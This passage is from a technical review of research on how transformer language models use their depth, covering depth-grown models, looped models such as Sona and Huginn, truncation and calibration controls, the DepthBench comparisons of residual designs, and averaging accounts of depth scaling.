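Reasoning training made no consistent difference either. Hu and colleagues compared the original models with versions trained on long solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Measured by cosine on GSM8K, the ratio stayed at 0.65 for the 14-billion-parameter model, rose from 0.43 to 0.61 for the 7-billion one and fell from 0.73 to 0.67 for the largest. The trained versions probably reason better because they write more tokens, each of which gives the model another pass through its blocks. These versions started from the original models' weights, so the comparison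 shows the effect of additional training, and a model trained for reasoning from the beginning might differ.

The three scores often disagree about the same model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, 33 of 48 blocks are effective by the cosine score and 46 by the overlap score. On GSM8K, the ratio for the smallest DeepSeek-trained model is 0.61, 0.07 or 0.86, depending on the score. Hu and colleagues warn that their measures, especially the two based on the lens, are somewhat unstable. High lens ratios may also reflect how late Qwen2.5 models become readable.

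The cosine score is hard to interpret for a different reason. When a block's output has a cosine of 0.2 with the stream, 98% of its length still lies at a right angle to the stream:

√(1 − 0.2²) = 0.98

A positive cosine therefore doesn't mean that a block only strengthens what is already there. Most of its output may still be new.

### Models grown during training

If ordinary training produces late blocks that mostly refine, a different training procedure might give them more to do. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues tested models that start with four blocks and gain four more at each stage of training. An existing method, MIDAS, copies the middle group of four and inserts the copy next to it. Their own variant, LIDAS, copies the four blocks around the exact middle of the network. The copied blocks then train separately from the originals.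 Because the model has fewer blocks in the early stages, growing it took about 23% less computation than training it at full depth throughout.

They trained a 24-block model with 1.7 billion parameters and a narrower 32-block model with 360 million. To test early exit, they took the tuned-lens prediction after each block as the answer. One task was to find the value of a variable in a list of assignments. The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model came close to its final accuracy by block 18, while both grown models kept improving up to the last block. The grown models also had higher depth scores on MATH and MQuAKE, and skipping late blocks reduced their accuracy more.

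In the middle of the grown models, skipping the second block of a group of four strongly changed the output of the third. In the MIDAS model, that third block depended directly on nearly all the earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues rarely found this kind of dependence in the second half of ordinary models.

Swapping neighbouring blocks did little harm to any of the models, except near the input. When Kapl and colleagues swapped longer runs of blocks, the ordinary model quickly got worse, while the grown models tolerated swaps of up to four blocks fairly well. Swapping two middle runs of eight blocks reduced the ordinary model's performance to chance, but the grown models stayed above chance. But reversing four consecutive blocks badly damaged the grown models, especially when the four spanned two groups. The groups seem to do similar jobs, but the order of the blocks within each group matters.

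At 360 million parameters, the swap and reversal results were similar, but the evidence on depth was less consistent. The ordinary model again reached its best early-exit accuracy sooner on variable assignment. Both grown models had higher depth scores than the ordinary model on MATH, but by a smaller margin. Only MIDAS had a higher score on MQuAKE.

A model that did the same computation as an ordinary model but finished it in later blocks would also do badly at early exit, so needing the last blocks doesn't show that a model computes more. The benchmark scores help show whether the grown models gained anything. The table includes LayerNorm Scaling, which reduces the growth of the residual stream. The loss is measured on held-out text, and the other columns are scores out of 100.

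| Model | Loss | Questions from memory | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M, ordinary | 2.18 | 14.5 | 3.7 | 30.1 |
| 360M, LayerNorm Scaling | 2.16 | 14.9 | 2.9 | 31.4 |
| 360M, MIDAS | 2.18 | 13.8 | 4.4 | 28.2 |
| 360M, LIDAS | 2.16 | 14.6 | 4.4 | 31.2 |
| 1.7B, ordinary | 1.96 | 18.6 | 13.8 | 34.8 |
| 1.7B, LayerNorm Scaling | 1.97 | 18.6 | 11.0 | 44.4 |
| 1.7B, MIDAS | 1.97 | 18.5 | 16.1 | 40.9 |
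| 1.7B, LIDAS | 1.96 | 19.1 | 18.6 | 47.3 |

The primitives are simple multiple-choice tasks, such as copying a word from a list or looking up a variable. At 1.7 billion parameters, LIDAS beat ordinary training by 4.8 points on word problems and 12.5 on primitives, though both models had the same loss. After further training on mathematical web pages, its lead shrank to 1.3 points on word problems but was still 10.2 on primitives.

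The gains at 360 million parameters are less certain. When Kapl and colleagues retrained those models with a different random seed, MIDAS went from 1.9 points below the ordinary model on primitives to 4.2 above it, and LIDAS fell slightly behind on word problems. After the further mathematical training, LIDAS was ahead on both kinds of task with both seeds. Kapl and colleagues report no second seed for the larger models.

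At 1.7 billion parameters, LayerNorm Scaling raised the score on primitives by 9.5 points, more than MIDAS did, even though it concentrated computation in earlier blocks. A model can therefore improve on these tasks without shifting work to its later blocks. On word problems, though, the ranking does follow the use of depth, since LayerNorm Scaling did worse than ordinary training and both grown models did better. But growth also starts new blocks as copies of trained ones, which changes how the weights develop and could improve reasoning regardless of how late the model finishes its computation.

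## Separating depth from repetition and a miscalibrated readout

Depth truncation means running only the first k blocks of a network and plotting its loss against k. The curve is hard to interpret as a measure of how much depth contributes, because truncation changes three things at once. The network applies fewer blocks, it does less distinct computation, and its readout receives hidden states it was not trained on. In the preprint *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) try to separate these effects with a set of tests they call the Depth Control Protocol. The central test requires a network that runs the same block several times.

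### How the readout distorts the curve

Ouro-2.6B, a language model that runs its 48 layers four times, shows how large the readout effect can be. Its readout was trained to predict from the hidden state at the end of every pass. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, used the logit lens to measure how far the prediction at other depths diverged from the final one. The divergence was 0.1 nats at the end of the third pass, with 48 layer applications still to come, and 0.8 nats with only one still to come. Stopping one layer early therefore disturbs the prediction more than stopping 48 layers early, because the readout was never trained on the state just before the end.

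A readout can also favour the right tokens and be too confident about them. Suppose a truncated network has to choose between two tokens. It always scores its favourite 2 points above the other, which gives that token a probability of 88%, but it is right only 70% of the time. Its average loss is

−0.7 × ln(0.88) − 0.3 × ln(0.12) = 0.73 nats

Dividing every score by 2.36 lowers the probability to 70% and the loss to 0.61. The network still picks the same tokens, so 0.12 nats of its loss came from overconfidence alone.

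Researchers still use uncorrected curves. In *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 100 million parameters that runs the token-mixing part of each layer four times. They then cut the number of runs without retraining or recalibrating the model. The loss was 5.016 with one run and 2.558 with four (perplexities of 151 and 13), and they treat the successive drops of 1.586, 0.693 and 0.179 nats as the contributions of the added runs. They also trained a similar model with one run throughout, which scored 8.94 on 22 tasks, compared with 11.24 for the looped model. Task scores and losses are not directly comparable, but these scores suggest that looping helps much less than the drops in loss imply.

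### Four controls on a looped model

Dau and colleagues mainly tested Sona, their own 542.8-million-parameter language model for mathematics, because they needed to know exactly which depths a model had trained at, and developers rarely publish that. Sona has 16 ordinary layers, which run in every test, followed by two blocks. A full pass runs block 1 four times and then block 2 four times, making eight block applications in total. Sona is undertrained. One of the checkpoints had completed 40,000 of 110,000 planned steps, and accuracy on the target benchmarks was still in single digits, so they measured loss on 200 held-out mathematical documents instead.

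They used four controls:

- Prefix runs the first k of the eight applications and then stops, as in ordinary truncation.
- Repeat runs the first k applications, then runs the k-th one again until there have been eight in total.
- Suffix runs only the last k applications.
- Temperature recalibration divides all the scores by a number T, fitted separately for each k. A T above 1 means that the readout was overconfident.

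The table gives the loss for a fine-tuned checkpoint of Sona.

| k | Prefix | Prefix, recalibrated | Suffix | Repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6426 | 2.2566 | 2.4405 | 1.9595 |
| 2 | 2.4197 | 2.0453 | 1.9376 | 1.9492 |
| 4 | 2.1178 | 1.8533 | 2.3579 | 1.9987 |
| 8 | 1.2173 | 1.1967 | 1.2173 | 1.2173 |

In the prefix column, the loss falls by 1.425 nats, which raises the typical probability of the correct token from 7% to 30%. This looks like strong evidence for depth, but the suffix column shows that the number of applications doesn't determine the loss. Two runs of block 2 give a lower loss than four, and a slightly lower one than eight runs of block 1.

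### The gap in nats

Dau and colleagues divide the 1.425 nats into three steps, which together lead from one application to the full model.

| Step | Runs of block 1 | Runs of block 2 | Loss | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More applications | 1 → 8 | 0 | 2.6426 → 1.9595 | 47.9% |
| Distinct iterations | 8 | 0 | 1.9595 → 1.9987 | −2.8% |
| Adding block 2 | 8 → 4 | 0 → 4 | 1.9987 → 1.2173 | 54.8% |

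Running the first application eight times instead of once removes nearly half of the gap. Using all four iterations of block 1 instead of repeating the first makes the loss slightly worse. The remaining improvement comes when block 2 replaces block 1 for half of the applications. Dau and colleagues conclude that ordinary truncation overstates the contribution of depth about twofold in this model.

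That conclusion depends on what counts as depth. Applying the same rule repeatedly can be real computation. To find the square root of 2, start with a guess x and replace it with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, this gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142, so the rule must be applied several times to reach the answer. Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues (2026), in *Think Shallow, Solve Deep*, found something similar in small networks that apply one learned step 16 times during training. On Sudoku puzzles harder than any in the training data, more steps raised accuracy from 19% to 34%.

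In Sona's repeat runs, block 1 also starts each time from the hidden state it has just produced, so eight runs are a longer computation than one, even with the same weights. The −2.8% is a narrower result than "distinct iterations" suggests, because both conditions run block 1 eight times and apparently differ only in the learned vector that identifies the iteration. It shows that block 1 doesn't benefit from treating its iterations differently, but not that running it four times is no better than running it once.

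The prefix column gives another way to break down the same numbers. Going from one run of block 1 to four lowers the loss by 0.525 nats, and going from four to eight lowers it by another 0.119. Dau and colleagues reject this breakdown because its first step changes both the number of applications and the number of distinct iterations. In one of their test networks, using it would have raised the share labelled "distinct" from −1.6% to 88.7%. Their objection to the label is fair, but someone deciding how many times to run the loop would care about the total gain from running it again.

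### Why the calibration share is not a fourth part

Recalibration reduces the gap between one application and eight from 1.425 nats to 1.060. Dau and colleagues attribute this reduction of about 0.365 nats, or 25.6% of the original gap, to calibration.

This share measures the same gap in a different way, so it overlaps the other three, which already add up to the whole gap. The extra runs of block 1 may lower the loss partly by giving the readout a hidden state more like those it was trained on. That improvement would count towards both the 47.9% and the 25.6%. Recalibrating the repeat runs as well would show how much of the 47.9% remains once the readout is no longer overconfident.

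The 25.6% is also a minimum, because dividing all the scores by one number corrects the readout's overall confidence but not its ranking of the tokens. Since this recalibration leaves the most likely token unchanged, it can't explain why next-token accuracy rose from 59.6% with one application to 71.5% with eight.

The fitted temperature was nearly constant at 1.45, 1.48 and 1.43 after one, two and four applications, then dropped abruptly to 0.91 after eight. Sona had trained only at eight, and its readout was about equally overconfident at every other depth tested.

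### Diverse updates that do not improve predictions

One possible reason for the tiny distinct-depth term is that every application makes the same change to the hidden state. Dau and colleagues tested this by scaling the eight updates to equal length and computing

(σ_1 + … + σ_8)² / (σ_1² + … + σ_8²)

where the σ's are the singular values of the matrix of updates. The result is 1 if all the updates lie along one direction and 8 if they are all perpendicular. Sona scored 6.24. The updates were also substantial, with relative updates between 0.26 and 0.52.

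The applications therefore change the state in different directions, yet using four distinct iterations of block 1 instead of one changed this checkpoint's loss by only 0.0079 nats. Diverse updates are weak evidence of useful work because Sona's hidden state has 1,536 coordinates, and eight random vectors in that space would be nearly perpendicular and score close to 8. The distinct-depth comparison also leaves out block 2, which produces four of the eight updates.

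The sign of the distinct-depth term also varies between checkpoints. The term was −2.8% (95% interval −3.2% to −2.4%) in the fine-tuned checkpoint, +0.5% (+0.4% to +0.6%) in a pretraining checkpoint and −0.14% in one trained further with reinforcement learning. The intervals reflect only the choice of documents, and the difference between the first two checkpoints is about four times the width of the wider interval. Dau and colleagues conclude that the term is close to zero in this model, with no reliable sign. All three checkpoints are undertrained and related to one another, so a fully trained model might make better use of its iterations.

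### Training at several depths

If the readout is overconfident because it was trained at only one depth, training at several depths should correct it. Dau and colleagues continued training Sona for 1,000 steps in three ways, with the same data and random seed. One version always ran eight applications. Another varied the number of iterations within each block but always used both blocks. The third ran the first k applications, with k drawn at random from 1 to 8. The last column of the table is the share multiplied by the gap.

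| Training | Gap between 1 and 8 applications | Calibration share | Calibration in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1.3955 | 29.9% | 0.42 |
| Always eight | 1.3927 | 27.3% | 0.38 |
| Varied within each block | 0.7877 | 34.0% | 0.27 |
| Varied from 1 to 8 | 0.1224 | 5.1% | 0.006 |

Varying the total number of iterations from 1 to 8 during training almost removed the calibration effect, while the same amount of training at a fixed depth hardly changed it. This is good evidence that the training depths caused the effect in Sona, though it comes from a single seed. Varying the iterations within each block removed about a third of the effect in nats, but the gap shrank even faster, so the effect's share of the gap rose and the change looks like a failure by that measure alone. This training never stopped after block 1, where the truncation test stops for every k up to 4.

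The version trained with 1 to 8 applications also got worse at full depth, where its loss rose from 1.4421 to 1.5797. With one application, its loss fell from about 2.84 to 1.70. This drop of more than 1.1 nats is well over twice the gain from adjusting temperature, so the 1,000 steps mainly taught the network to make good predictions early, rather than just correcting its overconfidence. Dau and colleagues take the small remaining gap between one application and full depth as further evidence that Sona gains little from its loop. Training for short runs may instead have discouraged the network from using long ones.

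They also checked the protocol on three new networks with the same architecture, one trained at a fixed depth of 8, one at depths from 1 to 8, and one at depths from 5 to 8. They predicted that the calibration share would exceed 5% in the first and third. After 6,000 steps, the shares were 23.5%, −3.7% and 11.8%, as predicted. The third network is the most informative because varying its depth during training did not prevent miscalibration at depths outside the training range. The check supports the temperature control but not the repeat control, because the networks' true gain from depth is unknown.

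### Huginn-0125, a model that gains from its loop

The main counterexample is Huginn-0125, a model with 3.5 billion parameters introduced in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025). It has two layers at the start, a core of four layers that runs repeatedly, and two layers at the end. The number of passes through the core varied during training and averaged about 32. Dau and colleagues measured the following on their mathematical documents.

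| Passes through the core | Loss | Fitted temperature | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9942 | 0.98 | 36.2% |
| 4 | 1.5897 | 0.95 | 61.3% |
| 8 | 1.2376 | 0.96 | 69.0% |
| 16 | 1.1546 | 0.96 | 71.0% |
| 32 | 1.1528 | 0.96 | 71.0% |

Depth lowers Huginn's loss by about 1.84 nats (Dau and colleagues also give 1.83), and the calibration share is −0.6%. Nearly all of the gain comes from the first 16 passes. Huginn has only one core, so the prefix and repeat controls are the same test and the three-step division doesn't apply. Dau and colleagues count the whole 1.84 nats as a real depth effect, although it comes from running the same weights more often, a kind of gain they discount in Sona.

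A fitted temperature near 1 doesn't prove that the readout works well after truncation. The fitted temperature after one pass through the core is 0.98, even though training would almost never have used just one pass under the distribution that Geiping and colleagues used. The core also normalises its output after every pass, which may help keep the model's confidence steady.

Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin of Huginn that always made one pass. After 180 billion tokens of training, it scored 37.3% on HellaSwag. The looped model scored 48.8% with 32 passes and 29.2% when cut to one. The loop's estimated contribution is therefore 19.6 points by truncation, but 11.5 by comparison with the twin. Even a model with almost no measured calibration drift can do worse when truncated than a similar model trained to make one pass.

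Small calibration shares also need caution because recalibration lowered Huginn's loss by about 0.09 nats after one pass, far more than a temperature of 0.98 could achieve. The recalibrated losses may therefore come from a different set of documents than the original losses. A constant difference between the sets would cancel out of the gap, but other differences could still affect shares of a few per cent.

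How much the loop helps also depends on the task. With written reasoning, Huginn answered 34.8% of GSM8K questions correctly after 32 passes and none after one, by the strict scoring rule. When Lu, Yang and colleagues (*Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, 2025) made Huginn answer without written reasoning, accuracy rose only from 3.1% with four passes to 4.9% with 32, then levelled off. The loop evidently improves the prediction of each token but doesn't replace the written steps.

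More passes can even reduce accuracy. On a simple test of carrying digits, Viakhirev and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 69% with eight passes to zero with 32 or more. They also report that Huginn's hidden state did not settle for any of 2,585 tokens. Dau and colleagues found that random noise added to the state shrank by about 11% per pass. Both results could be true, because random noise spreads over all directions, while Viakhirev and colleagues measured the directions in which a disturbance lasts longest. Most of a disturbance could fade while the state kept moving in a few directions.

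A flat truncation curve is easier to interpret than a steep one, because there is no drop in performance that an unfamiliar hidden state could explain. In an earlier training run that Geiping and colleagues abandoned, perplexity was the same with one pass as with 32, so the additional passes were not helping. The model had learned to ignore the state from the previous pass.

### What carries over to ordinary transformers

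Each layer of an ordinary transformer has its own weights, trained for one position in the stack. Repeating a layer creates a different model, so the repeat control can't separate the effect of the number of layer applications from the effect of distinct computation. Dau and colleagues tried this control on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which has 28 layers. Stopping after layer 14 gave a loss of 9.44, and running layer 14 another 14 times raised it to 15.12. The result shows how badly a layer can fail on inputs it wasn't trained on, but it doesn't measure how much the missing layers contributed.

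Milder repetition has had mixed results. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that simply repeating blocks of a trained model makes it systematically worse, and suggests that the hidden states move away from their usual range. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) reports gains from repeating four middle layers with a more careful update rule. In *There Is No Free Loop*, Sukthanker and Cameron (2026) added loops to trained Qwen models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and trained them further. Only the smallest looped model outperformed both the same model trained without a loop and the best unlooped use of the same computation.

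The calibration concern also applies to ordinary transformers, because truncating one gives its readout unfamiliar states. On general text, the fitted temperature of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was 1.91 with four layers and 1.03 with all 28, and calibration accounted for 16.5% of the gap. On mathematical text, Dau and colleagues report that calibration accounted for 3.3% in one analysis and 8.0% in another. The model was already somewhat miscalibrated on that text at full depth, which may have hidden part of the effect.

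Calibration's share of the loss increase also depends on how many layers are removed. The 3.3% comes from comparing seven layers with 28, a cut that raises the loss by almost 10 nats. By the same calculation, removing only the last two layers raises the loss by 1.01 nats, of which calibration accounts for 0.18, or 18%. Layer pruning usually involves cuts closer to this size, so calibration may matter more there than the 3.3% suggests.

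Recalibration could reduce the rise in perplexity after a deletion, but it would not change MMLU accuracy when the score depends only on which answer letter ranks highest. Overconfidence therefore can't explain the sudden drops to chance that Gromov and colleagues found.

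## Retraining at different depths under a fixed budget

Someone choosing between a 16-block and a 32-block network has to train both from scratch with the same resources. Deleting 16 blocks from the larger network doesn't show how well a 16-block network would perform, because the remaining blocks were trained to work with the deleted ones. A frozen-block baseline doesn't show this either, because its random blocks take up parameters and computing time that a shallower network could use to make its blocks wider.

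### Twelve blocks that do no better than two

A network can pass the frozen-block test easily and still gain nothing from extra depth. Hao and colleagues trained ResMLP on CIFAR-10 with 2 to 12 blocks, using one random seed. They kept the width at 512, so the deeper networks also had more weights.

| Blocks | Weights | Backpropagation | FA | DFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 million | 59.9% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
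| 4 | 3.7 million | 60.3% | 42.4% | 31.4% |
| 6 | 4.7 million | 60.2% | 40.1% | 31.0% |
| 8 | 5.8 million | 58.9% | 40.9% | 30.6% |
| 12 | 7.9 million | 59.4% | 40.4% | 30.9% |

With backpropagation, the twelve-block network scores half a point lower than the two-block one, despite having three times as many weights. The frozen-block baseline showed that trained blocks are far better than random ones here, but two trained blocks are enough to match the twelve-block network's score.

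The small differences between depths may be noise, since the same two-block network scored up to 0.8 points higher in other experiments by Hao and colleagues. They also used one learning rate for every depth, and 12 blocks might have improved the score if the rate had been tuned for that depth. FA improves by 7.5 points between two blocks and four, several times the variation between its two-block runs, but it doesn't improve beyond four.

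The sweep doesn't include a shallow network widened to have as many weights as the deeper ones. A two-block ResMLP would need a width of about 1,070 to match the twelve-block one. Hao and colleagues' main experiments allow a rough comparison. Four blocks of width 256 scored 61.5%, slightly better than the 60.7% from two blocks of width 512, with half as many weights. Neither width nor depth raises accuracy much above 60%, so the limit is probably due to this type of network or its training recipe.

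### What has to stay fixed

For a transformer with L blocks of width d and a vocabulary of V tokens, the number of parameters is about

N = 12Ld² + 2Vd

Each block has four d × d attention matrices, with 4d² parameters in total, and three feed-forward matrices of about d × 8d/3, with about 8d² in total. The embedding and the readout each hold one vector of length d for every token in the vocabulary, so together they have 2Vd parameters. If L increases while N stays the same, d has to shrink. This reduces 2Vd, so more of the N parameters are in the blocks.

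The table shows four of the model shapes from DepthBench, Wang and colleagues' comparison of language models with about 400 million parameters each. The last column applies their formula for counting operations to their 2,048-token training texts.

| Blocks | Width | Parameters in blocks | In embedding and readout | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,216 | 284 million | 122 million | 1.00 |
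| 24 | 1,024 | 302 million | 103 million | 1.05 |
| 32 | 896 | 309 million | 90 million | 1.07 |
| 70 | 640 | 345 million | 64 million | 1.22 |

The 70-block model has about 60 million more parameters in its blocks than the 16-block model, and its hidden state has about half as many coordinates. The extra parameters could improve its performance and the smaller hidden state could hurt it, but neither effect comes from running more blocks in sequence. It also does 22% more computation per token despite having the same total number of parameters, mostly because the computation needed to compare tokens in attention grows with L × d.

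The amount of training data can also be ambiguous. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Normalization Placement for LLMs*, trained a nine-layer model to imitate Qwen3-8B, either at full depth throughout or in three stages that each added three layers. Both versions used the same 3.11 billion tokens of text, but the full-depth model went through them once and the growing model went through them once per stage. Multiplying tokens by active layers gives 3.11 × (3 + 6 + 9) = 56 billion for the growing model and 28 billion for the full-depth model, so the growing model had twice the computation budget for the same amount of unique text.

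With post-LN, growing lowered the loss from 2.7607 to 2.7330. A full-depth run with as many layer-tokens still did worse, so extra computation can't fully explain the gain. With pre-LN, the growing model had a slightly higher loss than the full-depth one, 2.7658 against 2.7603, despite the extra computation. All of these runs used one seed.

The learning rate needs to be tuned separately for each design because the best values can be very different. Wang and colleagues tried four rates for each design. LayerNorm Scaling, which shrinks the input of later blocks, worked best at a rate five times higher than pre-LN's. DeepNorm, a post-LN variant, diverged at the rate that suited pre-LN. Within each design, though, the same rate was best for every shape, so a poorly tuned rate is unlikely to explain the effect of depth in the 400-million-parameter models.

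### Two designs that benefit from depth

DepthBench compares ten transformer designs, each trained on 8 billion tokens of educational web text. The designs share attention and feed-forward layers and differ mainly in how they normalise the signal and carry it from one block to the next. DepthBench compares all ten at 16 to 32 blocks, and Wang and colleagues extended three of them to 70.

Two designs consistently improved as they became deeper and narrower. In Hyper-Connections, four residual streams replace the usual one. Each sublayer (the attention or feed-forward part of a block) reads a weighted sum of the streams. The network then mixes the streams and adds the sublayer's output to each of them with its own weight:

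H_l = H_(l−1) A_l + F_l(LN(H_(l−1) α_l)) β_l^T

The columns of H are the four streams, A_l is a 4 × 4 mixing matrix, and α_l and β_l hold the reading and writing weights. All of these weights depend partly on the current token. In an ordinary pre-LN model, every earlier output reaches every later sublayer with a weight of 1. Here the output of sublayer i reaches sublayer l with the weight

β_i^T A_(i+1) … A_(l−1) α_l

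so training can send an early result mainly to the sublayers that use it. This adds only about 0.3 million parameters.

In Full AttnRes (attention residuals), each sublayer receives a weighted average of the embedding and all earlier sublayer outputs, instead of their running sum. It scores each of these sources by the dot product of a learned vector w with the normalised source, then uses softmax to turn the scores into weights. If three sources score 2, 0 and 0, their weights are 79%, 11% and 11%. The vectors w start at zero, so training begins with a plain average. Because the weights add up to 1, the average can't be longer than the longest source, whereas a pre-LN stream can keep growing.

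The table gives the loss on held-out text.

| Design | 16 blocks | 32 blocks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 2.759 | 2.782 | +0.023 |
| Full AttnRes | 2.751 | 2.718 | −0.033 |
| Hyper-Connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | −0.030 |

A change of 0.03 in loss changes perplexity by about 3%. These differences are small, and each figure appears to come from a single run, but the trends are steady across the shapes in between. Hyper-Connections and Full AttnRes kept improving up to 70 blocks. The 7% increase in computation can't explain the gains by itself, because pre-LN had the same increase and got worse.

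Most of the other designs, including LayerNorm Scaling even at its own best learning rate, showed a weak trend or did best at a shallow or intermediate shape. One of these designs, MoDA, applies attention to earlier blocks as well as earlier tokens. It has about 12% more parameters than pre-LN at 24 blocks, so its budget was not equal.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the deeper models gained only because more of their parameters were in the blocks. In a second set of models, they kept the blocks at about 300 million parameters and varied the depth from 16 to 84. As depth increased, the total parameter count fell from 425 million to 354 million because the embedding and readout shrank. Hyper-Connections and Full AttnRes still improved with depth, which is the strongest evidence that the model's shape itself matters.

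Among the 400-million-parameter models, deeper versions of the two designs were generally better at predicting the text of coding, science and mathematics problems, most clearly in science and mathematics. The test scored the probability each model assigned to reference text, so it doesn't show whether the models could solve the problems.

### Larger models and modified designs

Full AttnRes also improved with depth at 200 million to 500 million parameters and at 1.6 billion, where the depths were 28, 40 and 54. Hyper-Connections were less reliable. One 500-million-parameter run failed because its gradients exploded, and the 1.6-billion-parameter models showed no clear gain from depth. The failed run was the shallowest and widest of its group, which rules out great depth as the cause. Wang and colleagues blame sensitivity to training settings. They used a single learning rate for all the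 1.6-billion-parameter models, so tuning it might restore the benefit of depth.

Developers have proposed modified versions of both designs for large models, but neither improved steadily with depth. Manifold-constrained Hyper-Connections (mHC) make training more stable by requiring the rows and columns of each mixing matrix to sum to about 1, but repeated mixing can make the streams more alike. For example, suppose each of two streams keeps 90% of itself and takes 10% of the other at every step. The difference between them shrinks to 80% of its previous size each time, so only 11% remains after ten steps. When the streams become nearly identical, the network loses most of its separate routes. Wang and colleagues measured how many independent directions remain after mixing through the whole network. Of a possible four, mHC kept about 1.4 to 1.7 and ordinary Hyper-Connections 2.5 to 2.8.

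Block AttnRes saves memory by adding up the outputs of several neighbouring sublayers and storing only the total. Until the network has stored its first total, each sublayer gives almost no weight to the running sum and reads the embedding instead. This affected the first two layers of the 16-layer model and the first eight of the 32-layer one. Those eight layers can still do useful work, but they do it in parallel, so the model has fewer sequential steps than its nominal depth suggests.

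Block AttnRes nevertheless reached a loss of 2.715 at 20 blocks, slightly lower than Full AttnRes's loss at 32. A design that benefits more from depth doesn't necessarily produce the better model at a given size.

### Do the layer tests agree with retraining?

Wang and colleagues also ran skip and swap tests on the 32-block models. They left out pairs that began in the first quarter of the network, because the earliest blocks matter in almost every design. As in the earlier skip tests, the skip effect is the relative change in a later block's update. The swap effect is the change in loss as a fraction of the original loss. The table gives the share of pairs whose effect exceeds a fixed threshold.

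| Design | Skip effect above 0.45 | Swap effect above 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-LN | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-Connections | 7% | 35% |
| Full AttnRes | 16% | 46% |

A swap effect of 0.15 is large. In the pre-LN model, it corresponds to a change in loss of about 0.42, far more than the difference in loss between any two designs. Both the scores and retraining indicate that the late blocks of pre-LN models contribute less than those of the other two designs. But the scores don't predict which model is best, since Full AttnRes has the highest scores and Hyper-Connections has the lowest loss.

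Part of the difference may also come from how the blocks are connected, because removing a source from a softmax average changes the weights of all the others, even before training. Running the same tests on untrained models would show how large this effect is.

Deleting one block at a time gives a misleading picture of Hyper-Connections. When Wang and colleagues removed the first block from models with Hyper-Connections, accuracy on the ARC-Easy science questions fell sharply, but removing a later block usually lowered it only modestly. Pre-LN models showed almost the same pattern. Retraining shows that only the Pre-LN models get worse with more depth, whereas the deletion test would suggest that both designs waste most of their later blocks.

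### What the extra blocks cost to run

At a fixed number of parameters, deeper models are slower and need more memory. Wang and colleagues measured both effects by processing 4,096-token texts on A100 graphics processors. The number of operations per text rose from about 3.0 trillion with 16 blocks to 4.4 trillion with 70, and the memory that holds earlier tokens for attention more than doubled.

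Processing time rose faster than the number of operations, because many small matrix multiplications in sequence use the hardware less efficiently than a few large ones. Full AttnRes needed the most memory, since it keeps all the earlier outputs. Hyper-Connections took the most processor time, although by the paper's formula they add less than 1% to the operations of a 32-block model. Wang and colleagues compared models with equal parameter counts, so their results don't show which shape would perform best with equal processor time, since a shallower model could be trained on more text in that time.

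### Gains from averaging

Even when a deeper network wins a fair comparison, its extra blocks may not be computing anything new. Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, argue that most blocks in language models make similar attempts at the same job and that adding blocks reduces the error by averaging. They divide a model's loss into four parts:

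loss = A/d^a + B/L^b + C/D^c + E

Here d is the width, L the number of blocks and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that remains because text is partly unpredictable. They fitted the formula to about 200 results from the Chinchilla models, a family of language models that differ in size and training data. The fitted exponents were a = 0.98 ± 0.08, b = 1.2 ± 0.3 and c = 0.30 ± 0.01. Because b is close to 1, doubling the depth roughly halves the part of the loss that depends on depth.

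Averaging would produce this pattern. Suppose each of L blocks tries to make the whole change that the task requires, gets it right on average, and makes an independent error of length ε. If each block adds 1/L of its attempt, the lengths of the independent errors combine as a square root:

total error = (1/L) × √L × ε = ε/√L

Near its minimum, the loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to this error is proportional to ε²/L, where L is the number of blocks. Going from 16 blocks to 32 therefore halves that part, even though the new blocks perform the same function as the old ones.

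The hidden states fit this account. In Pythia-410M, 99.6% of tokens received similar, moderate updates from all the middle blocks. The states of the other 0.4% stopped changing early, and most of these tokens seem to be the first in their documents. Across Pythia models, the average angle of an update was roughly inversely proportional to the model's depth. If deeper models kept the processing stages of shallower ones and added new stages, their early blocks should have made updates of about the same size as before.

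Smaller updates could also mean that a deep network follows a smooth path in finer steps. To distinguish the two explanations, Liu and colleagues trained small student networks with 6 to 48 blocks to imitate a 128-block teacher. When all the teacher's blocks shared the same weights, its hidden state followed a smooth path, and the exponent b rose to about 3 once the students were well trained. When each teacher block had its own random weights, b stayed near 1. Successive updates were nearly perpendicular in those students and only weakly correlated in the language models.

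This is indirect evidence, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another mechanism could produce the same pattern. Deeper models in a family also tend to be wider, so the effects of depth and width are hard to separate. Their results also allow for some specialisation among layers. When they traced how Pythia-12B completes a sentence about the Space Needle with "Seattle", they found two groups of layers with different roles. Extra blocks may enlarge such groups without adding new ones, which would be consistent with the linear maps between a small and a large Qwen model.

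The formula also explains why depth can hurt at a fixed size. Going from 16 to 32 blocks in DepthBench halves B/L, but it also reduces the width from 1,216 to 896, which raises A/d by 36%. If both exponents are 1, the 32-block model has a lower loss only if the 16-block model's depth term is more than 0.71 times its width term. In pre-LN models the ratio was evidently smaller. With a fixed number of parameters in the blocks, the best width is proportional to the best depth, so both terms fall as N^(−1/3). This is close to the exponent of 0.34 for the Chinchilla models as a whole.

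Hyper-Connections and Full AttnRes may use their blocks differently. Averaging similar blocks should make their order unimportant, but swapping late blocks in these designs often does a lot of damage. Fitting b separately for each design would test this more directly.

### Adding layers above an unchanged base

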